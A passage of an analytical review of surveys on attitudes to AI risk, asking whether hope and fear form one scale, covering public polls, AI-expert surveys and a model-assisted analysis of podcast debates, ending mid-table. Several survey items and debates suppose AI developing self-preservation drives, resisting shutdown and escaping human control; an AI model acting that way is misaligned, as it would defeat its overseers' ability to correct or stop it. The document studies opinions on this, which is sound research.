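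One way to test whether a second dimension is real is to check whether the two scores predict different things. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that allows this test, conducted in early 2026 with 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Four statements described benefits of AI for economic growth, government planning, communication between parties and voters, and humanity's ability to deal with existential threats. Four others described the risks of unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters, and existential threats from AI itself.

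The variance inflation factor for perceived risks is 1.18, which means that the other measures in the main analysis, including perceived benefits, together account for about 15% (1 − 1/1.18) of the variance in perceived risks. The correlation between perceived benefits and perceived risks therefore can't be much stronger than 0.39, the square root of 0.15, in either direction. Two exactly opposite attitudes, measured as reliably as these, would correlate at about −0.82.

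The two scores also related differently to opinions on military AI. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses would be, from analyzing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Support rose by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of perceived benefits. With benefits and other attitudes held constant, support also rose by 0.13 points for each standard deviation of perceived risks, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected it to fall. They suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own military to have it before an enemy does. They also suggest that a high risk score partly reflects a belief that AI is important.

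A habit of choosing high numbers could also explain the result, since it would raise both perceived risk and support. An earlier experiment avoids this problem. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 Germans how willing they would be to join organized political discussions. Each person read about some discussions in which AI did a job such as summarizing the arguments, and others in which a human moderator did it. This habit would raise the ratings for both kinds of discussion and leave the gap between them unchanged.

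On average, people were 0.30 points less willing to join when AI did the work. Each extra point of perceived AI risk widened this gap by 0.13, and each extra point of perceived benefit narrowed it by 0.07. The two scores had opposite effects, as they would if they formed a single scale. Both could matter because each measured the same attitude imperfectly and picked up something the other missed.

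Two partly separate attitudes would explain the German and military results more simply than a single scale would. A defender of the single scale could still attribute the German result to imperfect measurement and the military result to a habit of choosing high numbers. But fear of AI could make people less keen to talk politics through it and also lead them to believe that their country's army needs it.

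*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) provides further evidence that worry about AI is not just the reverse of support for it. Its survey of 1,330 American adults in May 2024 measured worry about AI and support for developing it on separate seven-point scales. If worry and support were two ends of one scale, anything linked to more of one should be linked to about equally less of the other. But experience with tools such as ChatGPT was associated with 0.86 points more support and only 0.26 points less worry. Each extra point of agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI was associated with 0.22 points more worry but only 0.07 points less support. More religious people worried more about AI but were no less supportive of developing it.

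### How a survey can find twelve dimensions

Negative attitudes to AI can themselves divide into several factors. A 14-statement questionnaire adapted from one about robots covers only negative attitudes, yet answers to it form three factors: concrete uses of AI, hypothetical uses, and emotions and relationships with AI. Another questionnaire, on anxiety about AI, has four factors, including one about learning to use AI and one about losing jobs to it.

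*The Nature of Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Among Mass Publics* (Urbina and Smirnov, 2024) reports the most factors, twelve. It uses answers to more than 50 questions that the Pew Research Center asked over 5,000 American adults in November 2021. The twelve factors together accounted for about 60% of the variance, and most correlations among them were low to moderate. Four were about facial recognition alone, covering public surveillance, bias, policing and commercial uses.

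The choice of questions is part of the explanation. Pew concentrated on social media algorithms, facial recognition and driverless vehicles, and asked about each in detail. Urbina and Smirnov acknowledge that this range of uses is limited and that the questions may be out of date.

The number of factors also depends on the method. Urbina and Smirnov used the Kaiser criterion, which keeps every factor that accounts for more variance than a single question would, and often keeps too many. If 50 questions were unrelated, chance correlations in the sample would still make about half of the 50 possible factors meet the criterion. Urbina and Smirnov also looked for the point at which further factors added little, so their twelve are unlikely to be mostly noise, but another analyst might well have stopped at eight or fifteen.

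The choice of questions alone can change how many scales a survey finds. In a hypothetical survey, a general attitude to AI accounts for 25% of the variance in each answer, and an attitude to the particular use accounts for another 36%. Two questions about the same use therefore correlate at 0.61, and two about different uses at 0.25. A pollster who asks one question about each of twelve uses would tend to find one scale, while a pollster who asks four questions about each of three uses would tend to find three.

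| Questionnaire | First dimension | Second | Third | Fourth | Number kept by the Kaiser criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question on each of twelve uses | 31% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 1 |
| Four questions on each of three uses | 40% | 15% | 15% | 3% | 3 |

The people surveyed have the same attitudes in both rows, but the first pollster would report that opinion on AI has one dimension, and the second that it has three. Both would be describing something real, because the general attitude helps to predict answers about every use, while the attitude to a particular use, such as policing, helps to predict only answers about that use.

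Urbina and Smirnov's twelve factors are likewise compatible with a general attitude. If, for illustration, their average correlation were 0.3, a single shared dimension would account for 1 + (11 × 0.3) = 4.3 of 12 units of variance, or 36%.

In Jungherr and colleagues' survey on military AI, a model with separate factors for lethal and nonlethal uses fitted significantly better than a model with one factor. But the improvement was tiny (a comparative fit index of 0.987 against 0.982), and the two factors correlated at 0.96, so knowing a person's position on one would be almost enough to know their position on the other. The analysis covered 7,903 people, and with a sample that large, a statistical test can detect divisions too small to matter.

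A single score for military AI, averaged over six answers, still hides the effect of moral objections to autonomous weapons. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were about as supportive of military AI overall as anyone else, once their other attitudes were held constant. But when the question was about a system that destroys enemy units by itself, each standard deviation of objection lowered support by 0.17 points.

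### Groups of people

Latent class analysis sorts people into groups, or profiles, with similar patterns of answers. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) applied it to an August 2024 Pew survey of 5,255 American adults. Six questions asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection, and lost jobs. Three more asked whether they felt excited or concerned overall, whether they trusted AI with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough.

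The results of Rafe and colleagues suggest that Americans mostly fall along one continuum from low to high concern, although the researchers found four groups and concluded otherwise. Across the six worries, the typical answer was "somewhat concerned" among the Moderate Skeptics (17.5% of adults), "very concerned" among the Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%) and "extremely concerned" in the group named Extreme Alarm (29.1%). The fourth group, AI Ambivalent (10.6%), was the least worried and gave more varied answers.

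An analysis of this kind sorts people into groups even when they differ only by degree. The fit also kept improving as Rafe and colleagues added groups, up to the seven they tried, which is common when there are no sharp boundaries between groups. They chose four partly because, with five, one group would have held only 1.5% of the sample.

Particular worries also seem to form a single scale. At least among present-day harms, people who worry more about one tend to worry more about the rest. Rafe and colleagues measured these associations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association) and is usually well below the ordinary correlation for five-point answers. All fifteen pairs of worries fell between 0.33 and 0.45. Worry about lost jobs had an association of 0.33 with worry about biased decisions, 0.34 with worry about inaccurate information, and 0.38, its highest,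 with worry about losing human connection. These differences are too small to suggest separate groups of worries.

It is less clear that this scale measures an attitude to technology. The Extreme Alarm group was also the most likely to regard speeding, drunk driving and using cellphones at the wheel as serious problems in their communities, and drunk driving has little to do with new technology. A general tendency to worry would explain these answers, and so would a habit of choosing the strongest answer.

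One answer did not follow the scale. The Moderate Skeptics had the lowest opinion of AI drivers compared with human ones, lower even than the most alarmed group. Rafe and colleagues attribute this mainly to distrust of AI. But in their data, 79% of the Extreme Alarm group distrusted AI with important decisions, against 46% of the Moderate Skeptics, so distrust should have produced the opposite result. They also mention a more convincing explanation, that the most alarmed people are pessimistic about driving in general. People who think human drivers are dangerous may rate AI drivers more favorably by comparison.

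The name "AI Ambivalent" is also misleading, since 44% of that group were more excited than concerned about AI, the highest share in any group. The survey had detailed questions about six dangers but no matching questions about benefits, so it could hardly identify people who see a lot of both. An earlier study by Bao and colleagues covered both. According to Rafe and colleagues' summary, it sorted 2,700 Americans surveyed in 2020 into five groups. A third of them were negative about AI, 28.5% had both strong hopes and strong fears, and 24% were lukewarm. The two smallest groups were people whose views were ambiguous, at 7.5%, and people who were indifferent, at 6.6%. No group was simply positive. If those proportions are right, people with both strong hopes and strong fears outnumbered the indifferent by more than four to one before ChatGPT was released.

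### Does fear of extinction go with the other worries?

The six worries in the Pew survey did not include extinction. Palm and colleagues combined eight worries into a single score. One was that robots would become conscious, though a person can worry about that without expecting robots to kill anyone. Others included misleading photos and audio clips meant to sway an election, excessive policing, and children preferring robot kittens to human company. Answers about the eight worries had an alpha of 0.87, which implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between them.

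Better evidence comes from surveys that asked about existential threats. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,850 Germans to rate that risk along with unemployment, military escalation, loss of control over their lives, and manipulation of voters. The five answers had an alpha of 0.83, which implies an average correlation of about 0.49. The four risks in the nine-country survey of 2026 had an overall alpha of 0.78, which implies an average correlation of about 0.47.

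In the German survey, the answer on existential threats is more likely to be moderately correlated with the other four answers than weakly correlated. A weak correlation could produce the same overall average, but the pattern would be unusual. For example, if the other four answers all correlated with one another at 0.7, the answer on existential threats would have to correlate with each of them at less than 0.2. If the correlation between fear of existential threats and worry about jobs is close to the 2026 average of 0.47, about a third of people are above average on one and below average on the other.

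Worries about bias and false information are harder to compare with fear of extinction. The Pew survey covered both worries but not extinction. The two surveys that covered existential threats had no statement about biased decisions, and their closest statement to false information was about the manipulation of voters. Fear of extinction could be the far end of the same scale as the Pew worries, or it could be a mostly separate dimension.

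The table gives average agreement in 2026 for six of the nine countries, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), with 4 as the midpoint.

| Country | Unemployment | Manipulation of voters | Loss of control over lives | Existential threats | Four benefits, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.67 | 4.55 | 4.20 | 4.89 | 5.24 |
| France | 5.47 | 5.33 | 5.31 | 5.65 | 4.25 |
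| Germany | 4.49 | 5.11 | 5.05 | 5.03 | 4.25 |
| Taiwan | 5.29 | 4.81 | 5.11 | 5.33 | 5.00 |
| United Kingdom | 5.36 | 5.28 | 5.34 | 5.60 | 4.37 |
| United States | 5.23 | 5.16 | 5.27 | 5.59 | 4.55 |

In every country here except Germany, people agreed more with the statement about existential threats than with statements about any other risk. The English wording is easy to agree with because it says only that "unchecked" development "could" pose such threats, so even someone who thinks extinction very unlikely might agree. The German version says that uncontrolled development *will* be an existential threat, which may be one reason Germans agreed less.

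Other wordings produce much less alarming results. In the American poll from early summer 2026, 27% of voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In June 2023, according to PsyPost, most of the 402 Americans in an online study disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Opinion may have changed since then, but the questions are too different to measure the change. People can agree that AI could threaten humanity, deny that it is likely to, and not worry about it, all without contradicting themselves.

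Average scores for both benefits and existential threats are high in Taiwan and China, so many people there must see both. If answers follow a bell curve, roughly 76% of American respondents agreed at least slightly with the statement about existential threats, and roughly 61% agreed on balance with the statements about benefits. These shares add up to 137%, so at least about 37% of respondents must have agreed with both, however the two attitudes are related. If the attitudes were unrelated, about 47% would have agreed with both. For Taiwan, the minimum calculated in the same way is about 52%.

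These estimates count mild agreement and leave out the many people who felt unable to judge. About 30% of the Americans did not rate all four benefits. The number who expect AI to do enormous good and also think it will probably cause human extinction must be far smaller. But a mild form of Dario Amodei's mixture of hope and fear seems common among Americans.

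## Do AI experts divide along one line?

Many Americans seem to feel a mild mixture of hope and fear about AI, which may be partly because many of them have thought little about it. Researchers who work on AI every day have had more chance to make their opinions consistent, so theirs should be the most likely to fall on one line.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study.

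Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from the most common objections to AI safety in 42 earlier interviews with experts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating for each of three lines of work.

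| Statement, shortened | View | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | – | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | – | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | – | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
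| Catastrophic risks are overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | – | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

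Experts who agreed with one "tool" statement tended to agree with the others, and the same was true of the "agent" statements. Field concluded that experts hold two worldviews, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent.

Two opposed clusters can be the ends of a single line. If, for example, each of the five marked statements correlated at 0.3 with those in its own cluster and at −0.3 with those in the other, reversing the scores on the two agent statements would make every correlation 0.3. The first dimension would then account for 1 + (4 × 0.3) = 2.2 of the 5 units of variance, or 44%, and each of the other four for 14%.

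The clusters group statements rather than people, so the people who rated them don't necessarily form two camps. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because someone can think newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

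If the experts do fall on one line, it concerns what AI is and whether people can control it. Someone who likes technology could be at either end. Robin Hanson, for example, can imagine machines replacing humanity and still wants development to continue. Experts' positions on the line do correlate with their policy views. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it.

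Field did not ask about nuclear power, vaccines or technology in general. The statement closest to the pro- versus anti-technology axis was about safety work slowing progress, and only 17% agreed with it. Opinions on it varied about as much as opinions on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, but they had little to do with a person's job. Judging from the published averages and spreads, job accounts for roughly 19% of the variance in answers about overstated risks and 2% in answers about safety work. Chance alone would produce about 2% or 3% in groups of this size.

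Averages for different jobs can't establish that opinions of safety work are unrelated to the two worldviews. The averages are as close on self-preservation drives as on safety work, even though Field treats belief in those drives as defining the agent view. Field's chart of the strongest correlations leaves out the statement about safety work, so its links with the other statements are probably weak. The correlation plots in the paper's appendix don't settle this, because they cover only the statements about AI welfare and how far away AGI is. The safety statement is also a poor measure of enthusiasm for technology, because someone who loves progress and thinks safety work helps it along would disagree with it as firmly as someone who wants AI development to stop.

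Field reports that views on AI welfare were hardly correlated with the other beliefs, so they seem to fall outside the line. If the line measured how much a person thinks AI resembles a living mind, those who see AI as an agent should have been much more willing to care about its welfare. The line may therefore measure something narrower, such as confidence that people can keep AI under control.

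These results come from a small and unusual sample. The figures are consistent with only seven or eight safety researchers and 14 people in industry, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. The choice of statements also matters, as it did in the surveys of the public. Nine statements drawn from objections to AI safety were unlikely to reveal a separate dimension of concern about present-day harms. One respondent commented that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another described slow damage from fake news and inequality. Both might well score near the tool end, among people who worry much less.

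Field suspects that some experts are unworried because they don't know the research on AI safety. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, only 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read the research. Familiarity was also a weak predictor. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with different goals would seek similar things such as self-preservation, had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variance.

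Field also had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about technology, and their opinions hardly changed. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found something similar at a Harvard talk by Soares, who believes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Of ten people in the audience who called themselves experts, eight gave the same estimate of the danger afterwards and two lowered theirs. These results suggest that experts' opinions are fairly settled, but a few pages or an hour of argument is a weak test of whether some experts are unworried because they don't know the arguments.

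### Optimists who allow for disaster

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran a much larger survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked respondents to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to assign probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst.

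Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Of those who were pessimistic on balance, 59% put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 5% or more. The published percentages are enough to calculate how the whole sample divides.

| | At least 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome | Less than 5% | Total |
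|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes more likely than bad | 33% | 35% | 68% |
| Everyone else | 25% | 7% | 32% |
| Total | 58% | 42% | 100% |

Being optimistic on balance correlates at about −0.30 with giving disaster at least a 5% chance, so either accounts for about 9% of the variance in the other. Splitting answers into yes and no weakens a correlation, and if the underlying opinions follow a bell curve, they would correlate at nearly −0.5, which is about a quarter of the variance. Some of that comes from the question itself, because every percentage point a person gives to disaster has to come from another outcome. Optimistic researchers therefore tend to give lower estimates of the danger, but knowing only that a researcher is optimistic, one could guess whether they gave disaster at least a 5% chance little better than by tossing a coin.

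The estimates of extinction risk don't look like they come from two equal camps either. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5% and the mean, as Kestin and Soares report, was 16.2%. Most researchers gave low figures, but a minority gave much higher ones.

The researchers' policy opinions were also mixed. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower than the current pace, 27% the current pace, and 39% faster. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. At least 9% must therefore have wanted both faster progress and more priority for safety research, and the figure would be 27% if the two opinions were unrelated. A single axis would wrongly place these researchers in the middle, as it would ambivalent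 members of the public.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that the framing of the extinction questions inflates the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that 15% of those invited took part, and that researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people dominated the sample, but it is less reassuring about the wording, because 5% is a convenient answer for someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but has no real estimate. If many optimists used it that way, fewer of them take extinction seriously than the table suggests.

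AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it listed the results as "coming soon" in its FAQ. In March 2026, the creator of a question about the results on the prediction market Manifold was still waiting for them and planned to extend the question's deadline.

In a more recent survey, a team at University College London questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers in summer 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two about equal, and 9% thought there were more risks. The team also asked, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers gave little support to the idea that researchers worry a lot about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, their paper on the survey, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026)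 object that a few powerful voices dominate public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats.

The London result does not necessarily contradict the 2023 survey, though some commentators treat it as if it does. Among researchers, as among American voters, how likely someone thinks extinction is does not necessarily determine what worries them most. The response rate in London was lower, at 4% according to AI Impacts, which makes it harder to know whom the answers represent.

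Support for slowing AI development may have grown among researchers since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress, but they were answering a different question, so the size of any change is uncertain.

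People who build these systems have also asked for a way to slow their development. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, begins by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future". It then asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace the automation of AI research, though it does not say that anyone should use them yet. The signers volunteered, so they may not represent AI employees generally, but they all signed a statement that expresses both great hope and serious fear about AI.

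### Twenty-four risks and three choices

Experts who agree that AI is dangerous may disagree about which danger matters most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explored this in a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions, see the group's answers and reasons, then answer again. The study's 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025.

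When experts each picked the three risks that most concerned them for the next five years, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by only 26.8%. Next came concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). If everyone had picked at random, 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

This is not good evidence against a single scale of worry, because an expert's top three shows which risks they worry about most but not how much they worry overall. An expert who rates all 24 risks between 8 and 10 can pick the same three as one who rates them all between 1 and 3.

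People who largely agree can also choose different top risks. The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. When scores are this close, small differences in experience or in how people read the definitions could produce very different top threes.

The spread would be evidence of a second dimension if experts who chose one risk also tended to choose certain others. For example, if choices were unrelated, about 4% of the experts would pick both the risk of weapons and cyberattacks and the risk of dangerous capabilities. If 15% picked both, and few of them also picked disinformation or inequality, that would suggest that one group of experts worries about disasters and another about social harms. Saeri and colleagues report how often experts chose each risk, which doesn't show which risks were chosen together. They have published their data,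 so someone could check.

Their severity ratings make it harder to separate present-day harms from disasters. If nobody took extra precautions, the experts put the chance that false information, a familiar present-day harm, would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 12.8%. That is lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities but of the same order of magnitude. However, the definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in losses or damage to democracy on a civilizational scale, as well as a million deaths, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of mass death.

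Some sharp divisions among experts concern forecasts that have little to do with liking technology. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 experts who would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035. 46% expected a few actors to keep that ability and 54% expected it to spread to dozens, with few in between. CFR attributes the split to a technical disagreement over whether progress will keep requiring more and more computing power. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 researchers, found that academics were more doubtful than researchers at leading companies that AI would bring explosive growth. Yet 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

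### The gap between experts and the public

Experts are more optimistic about AI than the public is. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 people who research or develop AI with 212 members of the public. Among the practitioners, 46% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 83% of the public. For its future effect, the figures were 51% and 77%. The respondents came from mailing lists, social media and a survey-swapping site, so the percentages can't be generalized to whole populations. But Pew's 2025 comparison of more than 5,000 American adults with more than 1,000 published AI researchers also found the experts much more optimistic, especially about medical care and the economy.

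The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* describes a growing distance between expert optimism and public anxiety. A difference in averages doesn't show whether opinions within either group vary along one dimension or several. If every expert became one point more optimistic on every question, the gap would widen, but the correlations among experts' answers would stay the same.

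Mixing the two groups can even create a correlation that neither contains. Suppose that hope for medicine and trust in AI companies are unrelated among experts, and unrelated among the public, but that experts score one standard deviation higher on both. In a sample with equal numbers of each, belonging to one group or the other adds 0.25 to the variance of each answer and 0.25 to their covariance, the amount by which they vary together. The correlation is then

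0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2.

A gap of one standard deviation between experts and the public is realistic. If opinions follow a bell curve, that is about the distance between 46% and 83% in Loakman and Lin's results. A researcher who pooled the two groups would find a weak general attitude to AI that only reflected the difference between them.

Practitioners and the public agreed more about particular uses of AI than their overall verdicts suggest. Both groups ranked the areas where AI does good or harm in much the same order, with the reliability of information as the worst affected. However, 56% of the public respondents saw no net benefit in any of the areas listed, against 21% of the practitioners. Respondents who gave this answer either rejected AI in every area or chose the quickest answer. In this sample, a single scale from good to bad may describe much of the public better than the experts,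 who more often liked AI in some areas and disliked it in others.

On at least one measure, the public expects less from AI than experts do, so higher expectations don't explain why it is gloomier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, the typical member of the public expected AI to succeed by 2037 at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, while the typical expert expected this by 2030. Steven Pinker is calm partly because he expects less of AI, but the public also expects less and still likes AI less than experts do.

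About 30% of the public respondents surveyed by Loakman and Lin worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's. That is only about 64 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and people who work in technology don't necessarily like it. But if support for AI came mostly from liking technology, this group's answers ought to have been different.

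## What do people who disagree about AI risk disagree about?

Most surveys record people's opinions but not their reasons. Recorded arguments include the reasons, so they can be used to test the single axis in a different way. If attitudes to AI risk came down to being for or against technology, an optimist and a pessimist who argued for long enough should find that they disagree about whether progress is good.

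People who disagree about AI risk might want the same things but expect different outcomes. Suppose two villagers quarrel over a new dam. If only one expects it to burst, they disagree about a forecast, and an engineer might settle the matter. If both expect it to hold but flood the old graveyard, and only one of them minds, their disagreement is about values, and an engineer can't settle it.

### Three debates on one podcast

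In *Why They Disagree* (first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for where opposing arguments about AI diverge. They studied nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Its interviews last two or three hours each, and many are with AI researchers and company founders.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into current or past facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They also added premises that a guest's argument needed but left unstated. The two models worked separately at each step, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their results and made the final decision.

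The models then paired every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different guest. When the two conclusions contradicted each other, the models listed the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a "root" if settling the other clashes would not resolve it. On extinction, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions produced 7,526 contradictory pairs.

The table shows the average make-up of the root disagreements in three debates. The figures in brackets are the shares of each kind of premise in the arguments themselves. If guests were equally likely to disagree about any premise, the two sets of figures would be roughly the same.

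| Kind of premise | Extinction | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Values | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 30% (26%) |
| Definitions | 4% (5%) | 0.2% (2%) | 10% (4%) |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements about extinction concern causes and forecasts. Clashes over values make up only 11%, so disagreement about whether progress is good can account for no more than that. Guests rarely raised that question directly. Koçak and colleagues grouped the optimists' arguments about extinction into 38 lines of reasoning, and only one, which four speakers used, includes the complaint that worry about AI gets in the way of progress.

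Values matter more in the debate on companionship, where guests argued about whether a relationship with an AI can be genuine. But this debate had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and chance could explain why values and definitions came up more often among the disagreements than among the premises.

The figures also depend on the models' judgment. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But seven months earlier, the models had found only 109 arguments in the same 30 summaries, so the output can change a good deal when researchers revise the instructions. The students did not check the later steps, in which the models classify each clash and identify the roots. Causes and forecasts are especially hard to tell apart, since a claim that good AI systems will be able to stop bad ones could count as either. The models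 probably separate values from those two more reliably.

### Why LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree

One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. In separate episodes, LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, while Yampolskiy concluded that it is impossible to guarantee permanent safety.

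The models found seven clashes between them, three of which were roots:

- LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, through systems first as smart as a cat and then smarter, with engineers adding safeguards at each stage. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving, rewrite themselves and deal with malicious people.
- LeCun thinks that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy answers that an existential disaster allows no second chance.
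- LeCun says that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy does not think a record of recoverable mistakes applies to one that nobody survives.

The other four disagreements all follow from the one about gradual progress. For example, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by improving it over decades, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. If they agreed on how AI would develop, they would have little reason to argue about which comparison was apt.

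The two men could disagree in this way even if they liked technology equally. They differ over whether people can keep AI under control, much as Field's experts divided between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent. Koçak and colleagues add that both men treat human extinction as unacceptable. The two extracted arguments contain no premises about values, so Koçak and colleagues are assuming that both men hold this view without stating it, which is surely a safe assumption.

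LeCun and Yampolskiy may still differ in values, though less obviously. Someone can consistently believe that a risk is manageable and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, as most airline passengers do about flying. The two may disagree about how certain of safety people should be before building a dangerous machine, which is partly a question of values. The models, however, traced the whole dispute to forecasts, causes and facts.

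Guests who disagreed over values did not necessarily disagree about progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect automation to eliminate jobs, and Dalio agrees that automation is beneficial on average. But he wants governments to treat the job losses as an emergency, because he thinks the gains will go to too few people and the harm will not correct itself. Two of the four root disagreements between Altman and Dalio are about causes. The other two are about values, specifically what a society owes to people who lose from a change that benefits most others.

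Similarly, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the figures that Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot company Replika, gave for how much better its users feel. He prefers human company, and he thinks replacing it with AI would be a loss even if the replacement worked.

A few guests seem to disagree about whether extinction would be so bad. Four speakers took the optimistic view that machines could carry life from Earth to other planets even if biological humans died out. Two others gave a pessimistic version, in which machines outlast people because they can hibernate and repair themselves. The forecasts are almost the same, so these speakers differ mainly in how they feel about the outcome. Robin Hanson, who is untroubled by the idea of machine successors, would presumably side with the optimists.

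### Eight weeks of argument

Most of the paired podcast guests never had the chance to answer each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave opponents that chance in an adversarial collaboration, a structured exchange in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

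The project had 22 participants. The 11 skeptics were nine "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, and two experts. All of them had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued on a private forum, and met in pairs on video calls in which each had to summarize the other's position. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

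The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answer to this and several other questions.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
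| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI beats people at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
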